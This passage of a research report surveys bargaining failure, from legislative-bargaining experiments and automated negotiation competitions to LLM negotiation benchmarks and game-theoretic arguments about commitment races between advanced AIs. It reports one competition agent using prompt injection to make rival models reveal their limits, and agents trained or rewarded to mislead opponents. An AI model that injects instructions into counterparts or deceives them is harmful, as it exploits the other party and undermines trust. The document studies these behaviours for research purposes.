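Under majority rule, about half of the proposals in the first period were equal splits. The students then learned to exclude someone, and in the last ten periods 78% of proposals gave one player nothing. Proposers still paid their partners more than the theory predicts.

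Unanimity would lead to more failures even if each person voted the same way under both rules, because a proposal needs more votes. But individuals were also tougher under unanimity, rejecting 64% of offers at the predicted level, compared with 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a player who rejects an offer under majority rule risks getting nothing next time, while a player with a veto can expect another offer.

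Holding out gained these players very little. In the 22 cases where the group moved to a second round after a veto, the rejected offers averaged 28% and the new ones averaged 32%. Because the money had shrunk, the average offer rose only from about £5.60 to £5.76.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in small and large groups alike.

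Talking before the proposal changes these results differently under each rule. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes two studies of this by Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman. Under majority rule, the members who weren't proposing used private messages to compete for a place in the deal, so the proposer got more. Under unanimity, members mostly discussed fairness in public, which made the divisions more equal and reduced delay. But in another experiment, where every second of talk raised the chance of a breakdown, groups that needed unanimity talked longer and their negotiations broke down more often.

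The ease of agreeing under majority rule is a disadvantage when a group should wait. Suppose the cluster offers 24 hours today but will offer 30 if the three agents wait until tomorrow, so each can expect ten hours by waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give one partner ten hours and keep 14, so those two agree today and the group loses six hours. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give each of the others ten hours and keep only four, so it prefers to wait. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) found support for this difference in the laboratory.

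The best voting rule therefore depends on the situation, and groups seem to take this into account. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own rule. The groups tended to require fewer votes when decisions were costly to reach and a bad decision could do little harm to those outvoted.

### Three-way trading between people and machines

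Many groups don't need a single deal that covers everyone, because any two members can trade. Qian, Zhu and colleagues studied such a market in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. The players took turns offering chips of one colour for another, for nine turns in total. If both other players accepted an offer, the software randomly chose which one to trade with.

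The study compared 216 people with two 2024 language models and with Bayesian agents, which are programs built for this game. A Bayesian agent estimates the other players' values, proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and updates its estimates after every response. The table shows the share of the maximum surplus that each group achieved.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
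|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The maximum is calculated as if somebody knew all the values, so even perfect bargainers couldn't be expected to reach it. But the Bayesian agents' results show that the other groups missed many trades they could have found. The search also became harder with more colours. At the start of the game, a player had about 37 sensible trades to consider with two colours and about 251 with four.

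GPT-4o did about as well as people, but it traded differently. People tended to trade chips one for one. The language models often proposed trades that gained them almost nothing, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and other players accepted most of these offers. The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they offered. Other players often refused, but the Bayesian agents still achieved the largest surplus. In this market, a high acceptance rate was therefore a poor sign of efficiency.

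The game suited the Bayesian agents unusually well. They assumed that a player would accept any profitable trade, which was true because all three players in each of their games followed the same program. Qian and colleagues didn't mix the groups, so the agents never had to trade with people who might refuse a profitable offer because it seemed unfair.

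## How well do artificial negotiators bargain?

The Bayesian agents that beat both people and language models at trading chips follow an older approach, in which researchers write a program to negotiate one kind of problem. An LLM agent can bargain over almost anything its instructions describe, though not always well. Tests of both kinds of agent now cover hundreds of thousands of negotiations.

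### History: the negotiating competitions

Since 2010, researchers have entered negotiating programs in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). The competition began with seven participants and has now had more than 850, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*.

In a typical contest, two agents negotiate over several issues, such as price and delivery date, before a deadline. They take turns, and each can accept the last offer, make a new one or walk away. Each agent has its own utility function, which *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes as private and fixed. In the simplest version, an agent scores each issue separately and adds up the scores. The 2014 contest was harder because the issues interacted. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019)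 notes that even the smallest problems in that contest, with ten issues and ten options each, had ten billion possible deals.

An agent for these contests has to decide what to offer, estimate what its opponent wants, and decide when to accept.

What it offers usually depends on the clock. A common rule, which Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings described in 1998, starts from a high demand and reaches the agent's minimum at the deadline. If t is the fraction of the time that has passed, the agent demands

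maximum − (maximum − minimum) × t^(1/e).

An agent makes most of its concessions late if e is below 1 and early if e is above 1. Suppose A and B each start by demanding 16 of the cluster's 24 hours, and neither will accept less than 8. The table shows how A's demand would fall.

| Time passed | Late concessions (e = 1/4) | Steady concessions (e = 1) | Early concessions (e = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
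| 0% | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 25% | 15.97 | 14 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 15.5 | 12 | 9.3 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 100% | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If both agents concede steadily, they agree on 12 hours each halfway through the available time. If A concedes late while B concedes steadily, they agree after 72% of the time has passed, and A gets 13.8 hours to B's 10.2. Each agent therefore has a reason to concede late. If both do, they still get 12 hours each, but only after 84% of the time has passed. They would get nothing if the connection dropped at the 80% mark, by which point two steady agents would already have a deal.

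An agent can estimate what its opponent wants from patterns in the opponent's offers. In the example with separate daytime and night-time hours, if B keeps asking for all the nights while giving up more and more of the days, A could infer that B values the nights more. A could then offer the package that B probably likes best among those that are equally good for A.

Under a simple acceptance rule, an agent takes any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make. More elaborate rules also consider the time left. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016) describes an agent called Nice Tit for Tat. Near the deadline, this agent waits for an offer that it doesn't expect the opponent to improve, then accepts that offer to be sure of a deal.

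### What wins, and what the competition tests now

Most entrants in negotiation competitions, including the winners, have followed hand-written rules, according to *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024). Machine learning has since done better. In the main league of 2025, one agent negotiated with several others in turn, and its payoff depended on the whole set of deals. For example, a job hunter could talk to several employers but take only the best offer.

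Two agents, RUFL and SAC Agent, tied for first place. RUFL estimated the value of each possible deal by searching a tree of the deals that might follow. SAC Agent decided how quickly to concede as time passed by using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour to earn more reward.

In the supply-chain league, agents buy materials and sell products for simulated factories. For the second year running, agents that used simple rules for that market beat agents that used complex models of their opponents. The joint winners included AlmostEqualAgent, which tried to share the gains proportionally and agree quickly rather than bargain hard, and CostAverseAgent, which concentrated on avoiding losses.

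In the main league of 2026, agents earned rewards both for the deal and for misleading their opponents about their own preferences, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026). In a run of 448 negotiations in March 2026, a standard agent that conceded late scored 4,686, and one that conceded steadily scored 4,511. These scores include the reward for deception, so they are weak evidence of which pace gets better deals.

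Independent teams write the agents in these contests, so the results come from cross-play. The published rankings report the agents' scores but not how often their talks failed. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* is unusual in reporting some failures. On six of 50 ANAC problems, neither of the two algorithms it compared reached a deal within 50 rounds.

### Agents that learned to negotiate in words

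ANAC agents mostly exchange formal offers. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to negotiate in ordinary English. They collected more than 5,000 conversations in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other person valued each item. They first trained a neural network to imitate the people's messages, and found that it compromised too easily.

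The researchers then had the network bargain against a fixed copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won. It became more stubborn and negotiated for longer. Sometimes it pretended to want an item that was worthless to it so that it could concede it later, a tactic nobody had programmed. The tougher network also reached fewer deals with people, some of whom preferred to end the talks with nothing.

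Reward training could also damage the agents' language. In 2018, He He and colleagues addressed this by separating strategy from wording. One part of their system chose an action, such as proposing $50, and another turned it into a sentence. They could then use rewards to change the strategy without making the sentences repetitive or meaningless. They trained and tested the agents on bargaining over items from Craigslist, a website for second-hand sales.

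### Warm and dominant agents

People can change how an agent built on a modern language model bargains by rewriting its instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) used a competition to find out which instructions work. Participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent negotiated with every other one. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In the final, they bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

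Vaccaro and colleagues rated how strongly each prompt emphasised dominance and warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals more often in all the scenarios. These agents also earned more points on average in the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions.

Warm agents did better overall because they avoided impasse. When the researchers counted only completed deals, though, warm agents earned less than cold ones and dominant agents earned more.

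The participants chose their own prompts, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways that affected the results. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

Some successful tactics would not work on people. One agent used prompt injection, inserting instructions into a message so that the other model would follow them. The agent got opponents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make, and it was among the best at claiming value. But its opponents rated the experience very poorly, which hurt its overall ranking.

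The agent that scored the most points in the rental and job scenarios worked through its goals, limits and possible trades before making an offer, and hid this reasoning from its opponent. This preparation helped both sides, since the agent ranked in the top 1% for the total value of its deals and opponents gave it the second-highest rating of any agent.

All the agents in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The results show that different instructions can cause an impasse between copies of the same model, but the competition didn't test whether models from different developers have more trouble agreeing.

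### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues paired models from different developers. Each of the five models played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself. Each of these 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. A beneficial deal was possible for 400 of them.

The seller posted a price, and the two sides had up to ten rounds to agree. As in He's system, a model could argue freely in its messages but had to use a separate command to propose or accept a price. The models could also look up past prices, which made it easier to guess what the other side would accept.

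The table shows the results when a beneficial deal existed. The shares are averages over completed deals.

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
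| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 led on both measures in both roles, so in this test tough bargaining did not have to mean more failed negotiations. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin each round, more than any other seller. For an item that cost $100, its first three asking prices might have been $304, $192 and $141. Opening high let it make large concessions and still profit. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

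As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and spent the fewest rounds negotiating, so it may have lost some deals by giving up too soon. Only one of the five models behaved this way, so we can't conclude that fast concessions generally cause impasse. Flash did much better as a seller.

The other 200 products tested whether the models would refuse a bad deal, as the instructions explicitly told all of them to do. Buyers almost always refused, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave way to o3 when selling. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold to it at a loss in 9.5% of these cases, whereas o3 never sold at a loss to a copy of itself.

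### Training a model to hold out or to close

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 in reinforcement learning that rewarded them for getting a larger share of the surplus.

The next table shows how the larger Qwen model did against GPT-4.1 when a beneficial deal existed. The last column is the product of the first two, which estimates how much of the available surplus the model won across all talks, including those that failed.

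| Role and stage of training | Deal rate | Share in completed deals | Share of all available surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| Seller, after imitation | 49.3% | 58.0% | 29% |
| Seller, after reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |
| Buyer, before training | 97.3% | 23.3% | 23% |
| Buyer, after imitation | 71.8% | 44.8% | 32% |
| Buyer, after reinforcement learning | 95.5% | 22.0% | 21% |

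Imitation taught the model to hold out for better terms. When it was the buyer, the better terms made up for the deals it lost. When it was the seller, it lost about half of its deals and ended up with less overall. GPT-4.1, the other party, also lost its share of every deal that failed.

Reinforcement learning almost entirely reversed these changes. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because the part measuring surplus was positive for any profitable deal but zero both when the model walked away and when it accepted a losing price. Training therefore pushed the model towards closing deals, with little incentive to refuse bad ones. The smaller Qwen model, as a seller facing o3-mini, accepted losing deals in 0.25% of cases after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for such deals.

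Lewis's agents became tougher when their developers rewarded them for points, while the Qwen models became softer when trained toward the same general goal. Their starting points and opponents may explain the difference. Lewis's agents started out too accommodating and practised against an equally accommodating copy of themselves, so they could gain by demanding more. The Qwen models had already learned to hold out, and they practised against a firmer opponent.

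### Do models adapt to their opponents?

When two language models negotiate, it's hard to tell which one caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in TERMS-Bench, a test in which every model bargains over a price with the same simulated opponent. This opponent has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and an attitude that ranges from conciliatory to aggressive. Because the researchers know all of these, they can calculate a nearly optimal strategy.

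Each of the 13 models took part in 1,800 negotiations. The table compares four of them with two simple programs that give up a fixed fraction of the distance to their limit with every offer.

| Agent | Deal rate when a deal was possible | Share of all available surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
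| Program that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| Program that concedes 1% each time | 92.2% | 27.3% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their shares of the surplus varied widely. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a program that made almost no concessions. Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for every agent in their competition, so impasse may have been unusually common there, and warmth may have been unusually valuable.

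The models made poor use of what they could learn about their opponent. All 13 got a smaller share when the simulator's messages gave clues to its attitude than when the messages were uninformative. Zhang and colleagues found that friendly messages led models to concede too much, while pressure made their play erratic. The models' estimates of the simulator's hidden traits also did not improve over ten rounds. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the best possible estimate after every round closed only 1% of the gap between its results and near-optimal play.

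Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five bargaining styles, such as opening high and holding firm, or opening high and then conceding. No model changed style when it faced a different kind of opponent.

*LLM Rationalis?* found similar rigidity when it compared people with four language models. People adapted to the situation, while the models tended to stick to one end of the range of possible agreements, even when the balance of power changed. The study also found that better models did not negotiate better. TERMS-Bench suggests that they do, at least across the large gap between GPT-4o-mini and the 2026 models. But a model can improve at bargaining on average and still fail to adjust to an unusual opponent.

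A negotiator that concedes little can still reach a deal if the other side gives way. In TERMS-Bench, even the program that conceded only 1% at a time reached a deal with the simulator in 92% of cases. Two such programs would probably fail more often against each other, because after ten offers each would have moved less than a tenth of the way to its limit.

### Do models from different developers fail to agree?

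When a beneficial deal existed in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, copies of the same model agreed in 95.4% of negotiations on average. Pairs of different models averaged 93.5%, whether they came from the same developer or different ones. The lowest rate, 83.0%, was between two Google models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash buying from Gemini 2.5 Pro. How a particular model bargained therefore seems to have mattered more than who made it.

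Some of the missed deals may have been unavoidable. The models didn't know each other's limits, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies. In Liang and Xu's study, models from different companies always agreed, but they had less to find out about each other.

These results count against the idea that models from different developers will often deadlock just because their habits differ. They are weaker evidence about competing companies, because in these tests one team of researchers wrote the instructions for both sides, and Bergemann and colleagues gave every model the same advice on strategy. A company that wrote its own instructions might tell its agent never to accept less than 60% of the gains. If its rival did the same, the agents could fail to agree however skilled they were.

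Training could have the same effect. The Qwen seller that learned to hold out was bargaining with a model from another developer, and half of their possible deals failed, though nobody had tried to make the two incompatible. Two agents with this training would probably make clashing demands even more often, but Bergemann and colleagues didn't test such a pair.

The tests also left out most ways of making a commitment. An agent could say that its offer was final, but it couldn't prove that its owner had forbidden it to concede more. The only threat it could carry out was to leave the talks. As a result, the tests lacked much of the conflict found in the models by Nash and by Abreu and Gul.

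The stakes were also low. No one lost a contract or territory when talks failed, and the models had no reason to expect that a concession would hurt them later. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one-off negotiations. In repeated dealings, a warm agent might build trust, but a tough one might refuse a good deal to protect its reputation.

Zhang and colleagues tested chains of negotiations in which an agent carried its money from one deal to the next and paid running costs. The five best models never went bankrupt, while GPT-4o-mini did in half of its chains. This shows that small bargaining errors can add up. But the agents faced a simulated supplier with a fixed way of bargaining and therefore no reputation to protect, so the test can't show whether two agents would fight now to get better terms later.

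The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) comes closer to real competition in one respect, because each team designs its own agent and wants it to win. To measure the risk of bargaining failure between developers, a similar contest would need to let each company train and instruct its own model, allow binding commitments, and report how many good deals the agents missed.

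## Would sufficiently capable agents always reach efficient deals?

In TERMS-Bench, all but the weakest model closed nearly every possible deal. More capable agents might close every good deal and also find the best one. A serious argument for this rests on the idea that whenever an outcome wastes something, the parties can gain by avoiding it.

### The case for efficient deals

Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* applies this idea to AI agents. In one example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a fee for the diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour. If the fumes do $2 of harm and the detour would cost $5, the truck can pay $3 and both sides gain.

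People rarely make such deals, because finding each other, agreeing on terms and enforcing them would cost more than the deal is worth. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is causing these costs to collapse. *The Coasean Singularity* predicts that AI agents will reduce them dramatically.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that bargaining can fail to produce an efficient deal even when negotiating takes no time or effort. The strongest version of the argument therefore also relies on things that software might do better than people. If two agents can't strike a good deal because one doubts the other's claims or promises, both can gain by removing the doubt. They might be able to remove it if they could let each other inspect their code and bind themselves to follow it. On this view, agents would have a reason to remove every obstacle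 to an efficient deal.

We can test this argument against the obstacles that *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies. Suppose two states can divide $100 peacefully or fight for all of it. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each of them $20, so war is worth $30 to each. Both therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30.

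More generally, if the first state would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two states c₁ and c₂ as fractions of the prize, both would rather settle than fight if the first state gets a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This range exists even if one side is much stronger, as long as war is costly, the states don't like gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize.

Fearon concluded that rational states might still fight because they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, because they can't commit to a deal, or because the stakes can't be divided.

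### Stakes that nobody can divide

Indivisible stakes should rarely prevent capable agents from reaching a deal. Fearon points out that the parties can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another issue, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. When states don't use such methods, the reason is often political. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the rival candidates for the Spanish throne could in principle have taken turns ruling, but this would have violated too many conventions.

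A lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) therefore argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. In the example of the two countries that dispute a territory worth 10, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and war costs each of them 2. If the first country loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result but can expect 4 by fighting. If the second country loses, it can expect 2 by fighting. Whichever country loses will therefore fight unless both can bind themselves to respect the draw.

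### Promises that the other side can't trust

Powell found that commitment problems can lead to war when the balance of power shifts quickly and by a large amount. Suppose A and B share $100 a year for two years. Fighting costs each of them $20, and the winner takes all the money from then on. A would win with probability 0.9 this year but only 0.2 next year.

A can expect $160 from fighting now (0.9 × 200 − 20). If they stay at peace, A can get at most $100 this year. Next year, B could expect $60 from fighting, so it would leave A no more than $40. Peace is therefore worth at most $140 to A, and A attacks, although both sides know all these numbers. If B could bind itself today to pay A $70 next year, A would get $170 and B would get $30, whereas war gives A $160 and B nothing.

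Better information wouldn't prevent this war, and in other cases it can make war more likely. Powell notes that in 1939 Britain became increasingly confident that Hitler was an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. AI could also make the underlying problem worse, because a new model or a larger computing cluster might change the balance of power within months.

But software may be able to make promises that people can't. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program, because the other player's program would then defect.

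This program is brittle, because it would defect against a program that behaved identically but contained one extra line. Caspar Oesterheld designed a more flexible program in 2019. With a small probability it cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise it simulates the other program and does what that program would do against it. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one cooperates without simulating further. The programs above it in the chain then cooperate too. If the small probability is 5%, the chain is about 20 steps long on average.

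A program like this could guarantee B's $70 only if A knew that B would run the code it had shown. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways. An agent's code also doesn't bind its owner, who may be able to retrain or replace the agent later.

Krier discusses a harder case raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu. People with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier thinks public records and automated audits would give them more to lose by abusing their power. That seems right, but a government strong enough to switch off the auditor could still break its promise.

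### Secrets that agents could prove

When agents' values are private, well-designed bargaining rules can't fully replace proof of those values. Krier imagines a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, any of whom could hold out for a huge payment. Krier's solution is for the homeowners to privately report their minimum prices to a club, which makes the developer a single offer and pays everyone the same price. But homeowners can safely report their true minimums only if no report can affect that price, and a club that fixes its price in advance will miss some deals worth making.

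If the parties can prove their claims, the problem sometimes disappears through what game theorists call unraveling. The agents with the most to gain from proof disclose first, as when an unprofitable firm opens its books to a union, and others follow until almost none has a reason to stay silent.

Unraveling can fail if proving one fact also reveals another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries that dispute a territory. Only the second knows whether its army is strong. Inspectors could confirm this, but they would also learn which of two places is the second country's weak point, and the first country could then make a sneak attack there.

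Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each country 10. The second country would win with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and the first country thinks there is a 10% chance that its opponent is strong. If the first country offers 10, a weak opponent will accept but a strong one won't, and the first country gets 82 on average. If it offers 70, either opponent will accept, but the first country keeps only 30. It therefore offers 10, and a strong opponent goes to war because it expects to get 70 by fighting.

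If a sneak attack would cost the second country 15, proving its strength would get it an offer of 70 but leave it with 55. It therefore keeps its strength secret and fights. A 20–80 split of the territory would have left each country 10 better off than war.

The second country needs a way to reveal its strength only to an opponent that has already committed itself not to exploit the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton model devices that make this possible. Each party submits a device that can inspect the other party's device and follows two rules:

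1. If the other party has submitted the agreed device, reveal all private information and carry out the deal agreed for those facts.
2. Otherwise, reveal nothing to that party and take whatever action holds its payoff down the most.

If both countries submit this device, the strong country admits the inspectors, gets 80 and isn't attacked. A country that submits a different device learns nothing and is punished, so it can't gain as long as the agreed deal is at least as good for it as being punished.

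DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this works for any outcome that the parties can reach together and that gives each of them, whatever its private information, at least what it could get under punishment. An efficient deal that meets this test can therefore always be an equilibrium. Their result relies on four conditions:

- The parties start with the same beliefs about what the private information might be.
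- Each can prove its private information and cannot fake the proof.
- Each can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the other's commitments.
- They can all observe a trustworthy random signal, in case the deal requires a lottery.

Under these conditions, agents can get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Suppose A's block of cluster time is worth $60 to A and $96 to B, and both submit a device that reveals the true values and trades at the halfway price, $78. Neither agent can misstate its value, because the device reveals only what it can prove.

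The same proof works for a price of $65 or $90, and even for a rule that destroys half the gains. So the theorem shows that efficient deals are possible, but not that agents will choose one. If A's device trades at the halfway price and B's gives the buyer two thirds of the gain, each treats the other as a defector and they never trade. DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program, based on Oesterheld's, that responds to other programs' behaviour instead of their exact text. But two versions of this program that aim for different deals still fail to trade.

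An agent that shares its code may also expose its secrets before the other side has committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what both agents' devices allowed. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to leak anything else. But independently trained agents might be unable to interpret the commitments in each other's neural networks. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system or human institution had the transparency their result requires.

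### Why demands could still clash

In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear war that both would probably have considered worse than surrender. stefan.torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to prevent such a war. One reason is that highly intelligent agents can still have different beliefs.

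If both states in Fearon's $100 example were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from war and no split would satisfy both. Fearon doesn't count this as a strictly rational cause of war because, as Harsanyi argued, two fully rational agents with the same information should make the same estimate. But Fearon accepts that analysts with limited abilities can reach different conclusions from the same complicated evidence. A more capable agent would forecast most things better, but its opponent might also become more capable and therefore harder to predict.

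Harsanyi's argument is also weaker if the agents start with different beliefs (priors). stefan.torges points out that many priors are reasonable and no rule of rationality selects one. An AI system's priors might depend on the random numbers that initialised its neural network or on the opponents it met in training.

Suppose A and B can each either demand 16 hours of cluster time or settle for eight. Demanding 16 yields more on average if the other agent is more than 50% likely to settle. If each thinks this chance is 60%, each expects 9.6 hours from demanding 16, so both demand it and get nothing. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues more generally that an agent can know that conflict is harmful and still think beforehand that the risk is worth taking.

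Agents may also commit too soon. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then does better by yielding. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit before their opponents do, and so before they have thought carefully. In its example, two advanced AIs each resolve, long before they meet, to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by Nash's rule and the other by Kalai–Smorodinsky's, so they are locked into war when they meet.

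Being able to verify commitments doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, which would be 14.4 of the cluster's hours. If verification takes time, both may lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done. If an agent promised to back down when demands clashed, its opponent could demand more, so the agent may prefer a commitment it can't escape.

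Instant verification would help, because the slower agent would see the first demand and could adapt to it. The outcome would then be efficient, but the faster agent would get more, which would give both sides a reason to spend resources on being first.

*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even highly capable agents may fail to foresee the disaster and wait, because the pressure to commit comes early, possibly before they are wise enough to resist it. It also notes that people rarely carry out devastating threats, but that an AI could bind itself much more easily by altering its code. This argument is theoretical, and the post expresses uncertainty about how serious the problem is. Existing tests of AI negotiators mostly leave out binding commitments, so their high rates of agreement don't settle the question.

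### Can the agents avoid or repair a clash?

stefan.torges suggests that advanced agents might reason together about which axioms are correct, or at least find a bargaining rule that both consider acceptable. That rule would then be a focal point. But A and B would prefer different rules, and choosing a procedure to settle the matter would raise the same conflict again. stefan.torges calls these "incompatibility problems all the way down".

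The regress can end, because two agents that lose time by arguing may accept an imperfect rule. But discussion can't help once they have locked in their demands, and training might not encourage agents to reason this way.

Another approach is to remove the reward for committing first. B could refuse unfair demands at random, no matter when A made them or how firmly A is committed. An opponent that understood this policy would have no reason to race to commit first. But if A had locked in its demand before learning about B, the refusals would only waste hours.

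Renegotiation limits losses when agents make incompatible demands. Each agent keeps its original demand but commits to look for an outcome that is better for both if the alternative is conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues in which, under certain conditions, agents each prefer to adopt such a policy, and neither does worse than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. If A demanded 16 of 24 hours and B demanded 14, A would get at least ten and B at least eight. Up to six hours might still be wasted, and agents that expected to share those hours might make larger demands initially.

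The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use arrangements of this kind, known as safe Pareto improvements, but isn't certain. The AIs or their developers might rule out the option by mistake before anyone recognises its value. In April 2026, the group informally judged that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about these arrangements, though models have improved quickly.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) made a more confident argument, which relied on the idea that a superintelligence could avoid its rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had committed itself. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

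### Which failures would remain?

Greater capability should remove most failures caused by overlooking a good deal, such as a trade across many issues or a $3 payment that nobody had time to arrange. It could also reduce failures caused by secrets and broken promises, but only if the agents can verify each other's claims and code. Even highly capable agents would have reason to distrust each other if neither could inspect the computer the other runs on.

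Greater capability could make other failures worse. It may let agents bind themselves faster and more firmly, and it may shift power too quickly for old agreements to survive. Knowing more can also destroy a good deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals depend on shared uncertainty. In Myerson's coin-toss example, A and B both gain by agreeing before the toss, but if they could predict the result, whoever was going to lose would refuse.

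Capability doesn't determine which efficient deal the agents should choose. In Krier's example, it is efficient for the truck to drive past the house whether the family has a right to clean air or the truck has a right to use the road, but the truck pays a fee in the first case and nothing in the second. Krier accepts that agents can't decide who should start with these rights, and leaves that to law and democratic politics. If nobody has decided and the two agents disagree about the rights, each can insist on the efficient deal that favors it, and the truck may end up taking the $5 detour.

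## What could make bargaining failure between advanced AI systems less likely?

The truck's agent and the family's agent can't set their own starting rights, but someone with authority over both could set them before the agents meet. This would do little to help agents that doubt each other's claims, so each remedy has to fit the cause of the failure.

### From research agendas to funding calls

In a 2020 agenda, Clifton asked how AI systems could make credible commitments, which bargaining procedures would avoid costly conflict, and how current training methods affect cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues covered a wider field the same year in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, dividing the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions.

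Funders have since set up grant programmes on these questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, gave priority in its *Research Grants 2025* to understanding and evaluating AI systems' ability and inclination to cooperate. It favoured work on agents with different objectives, where it expects the most important failures to occur.

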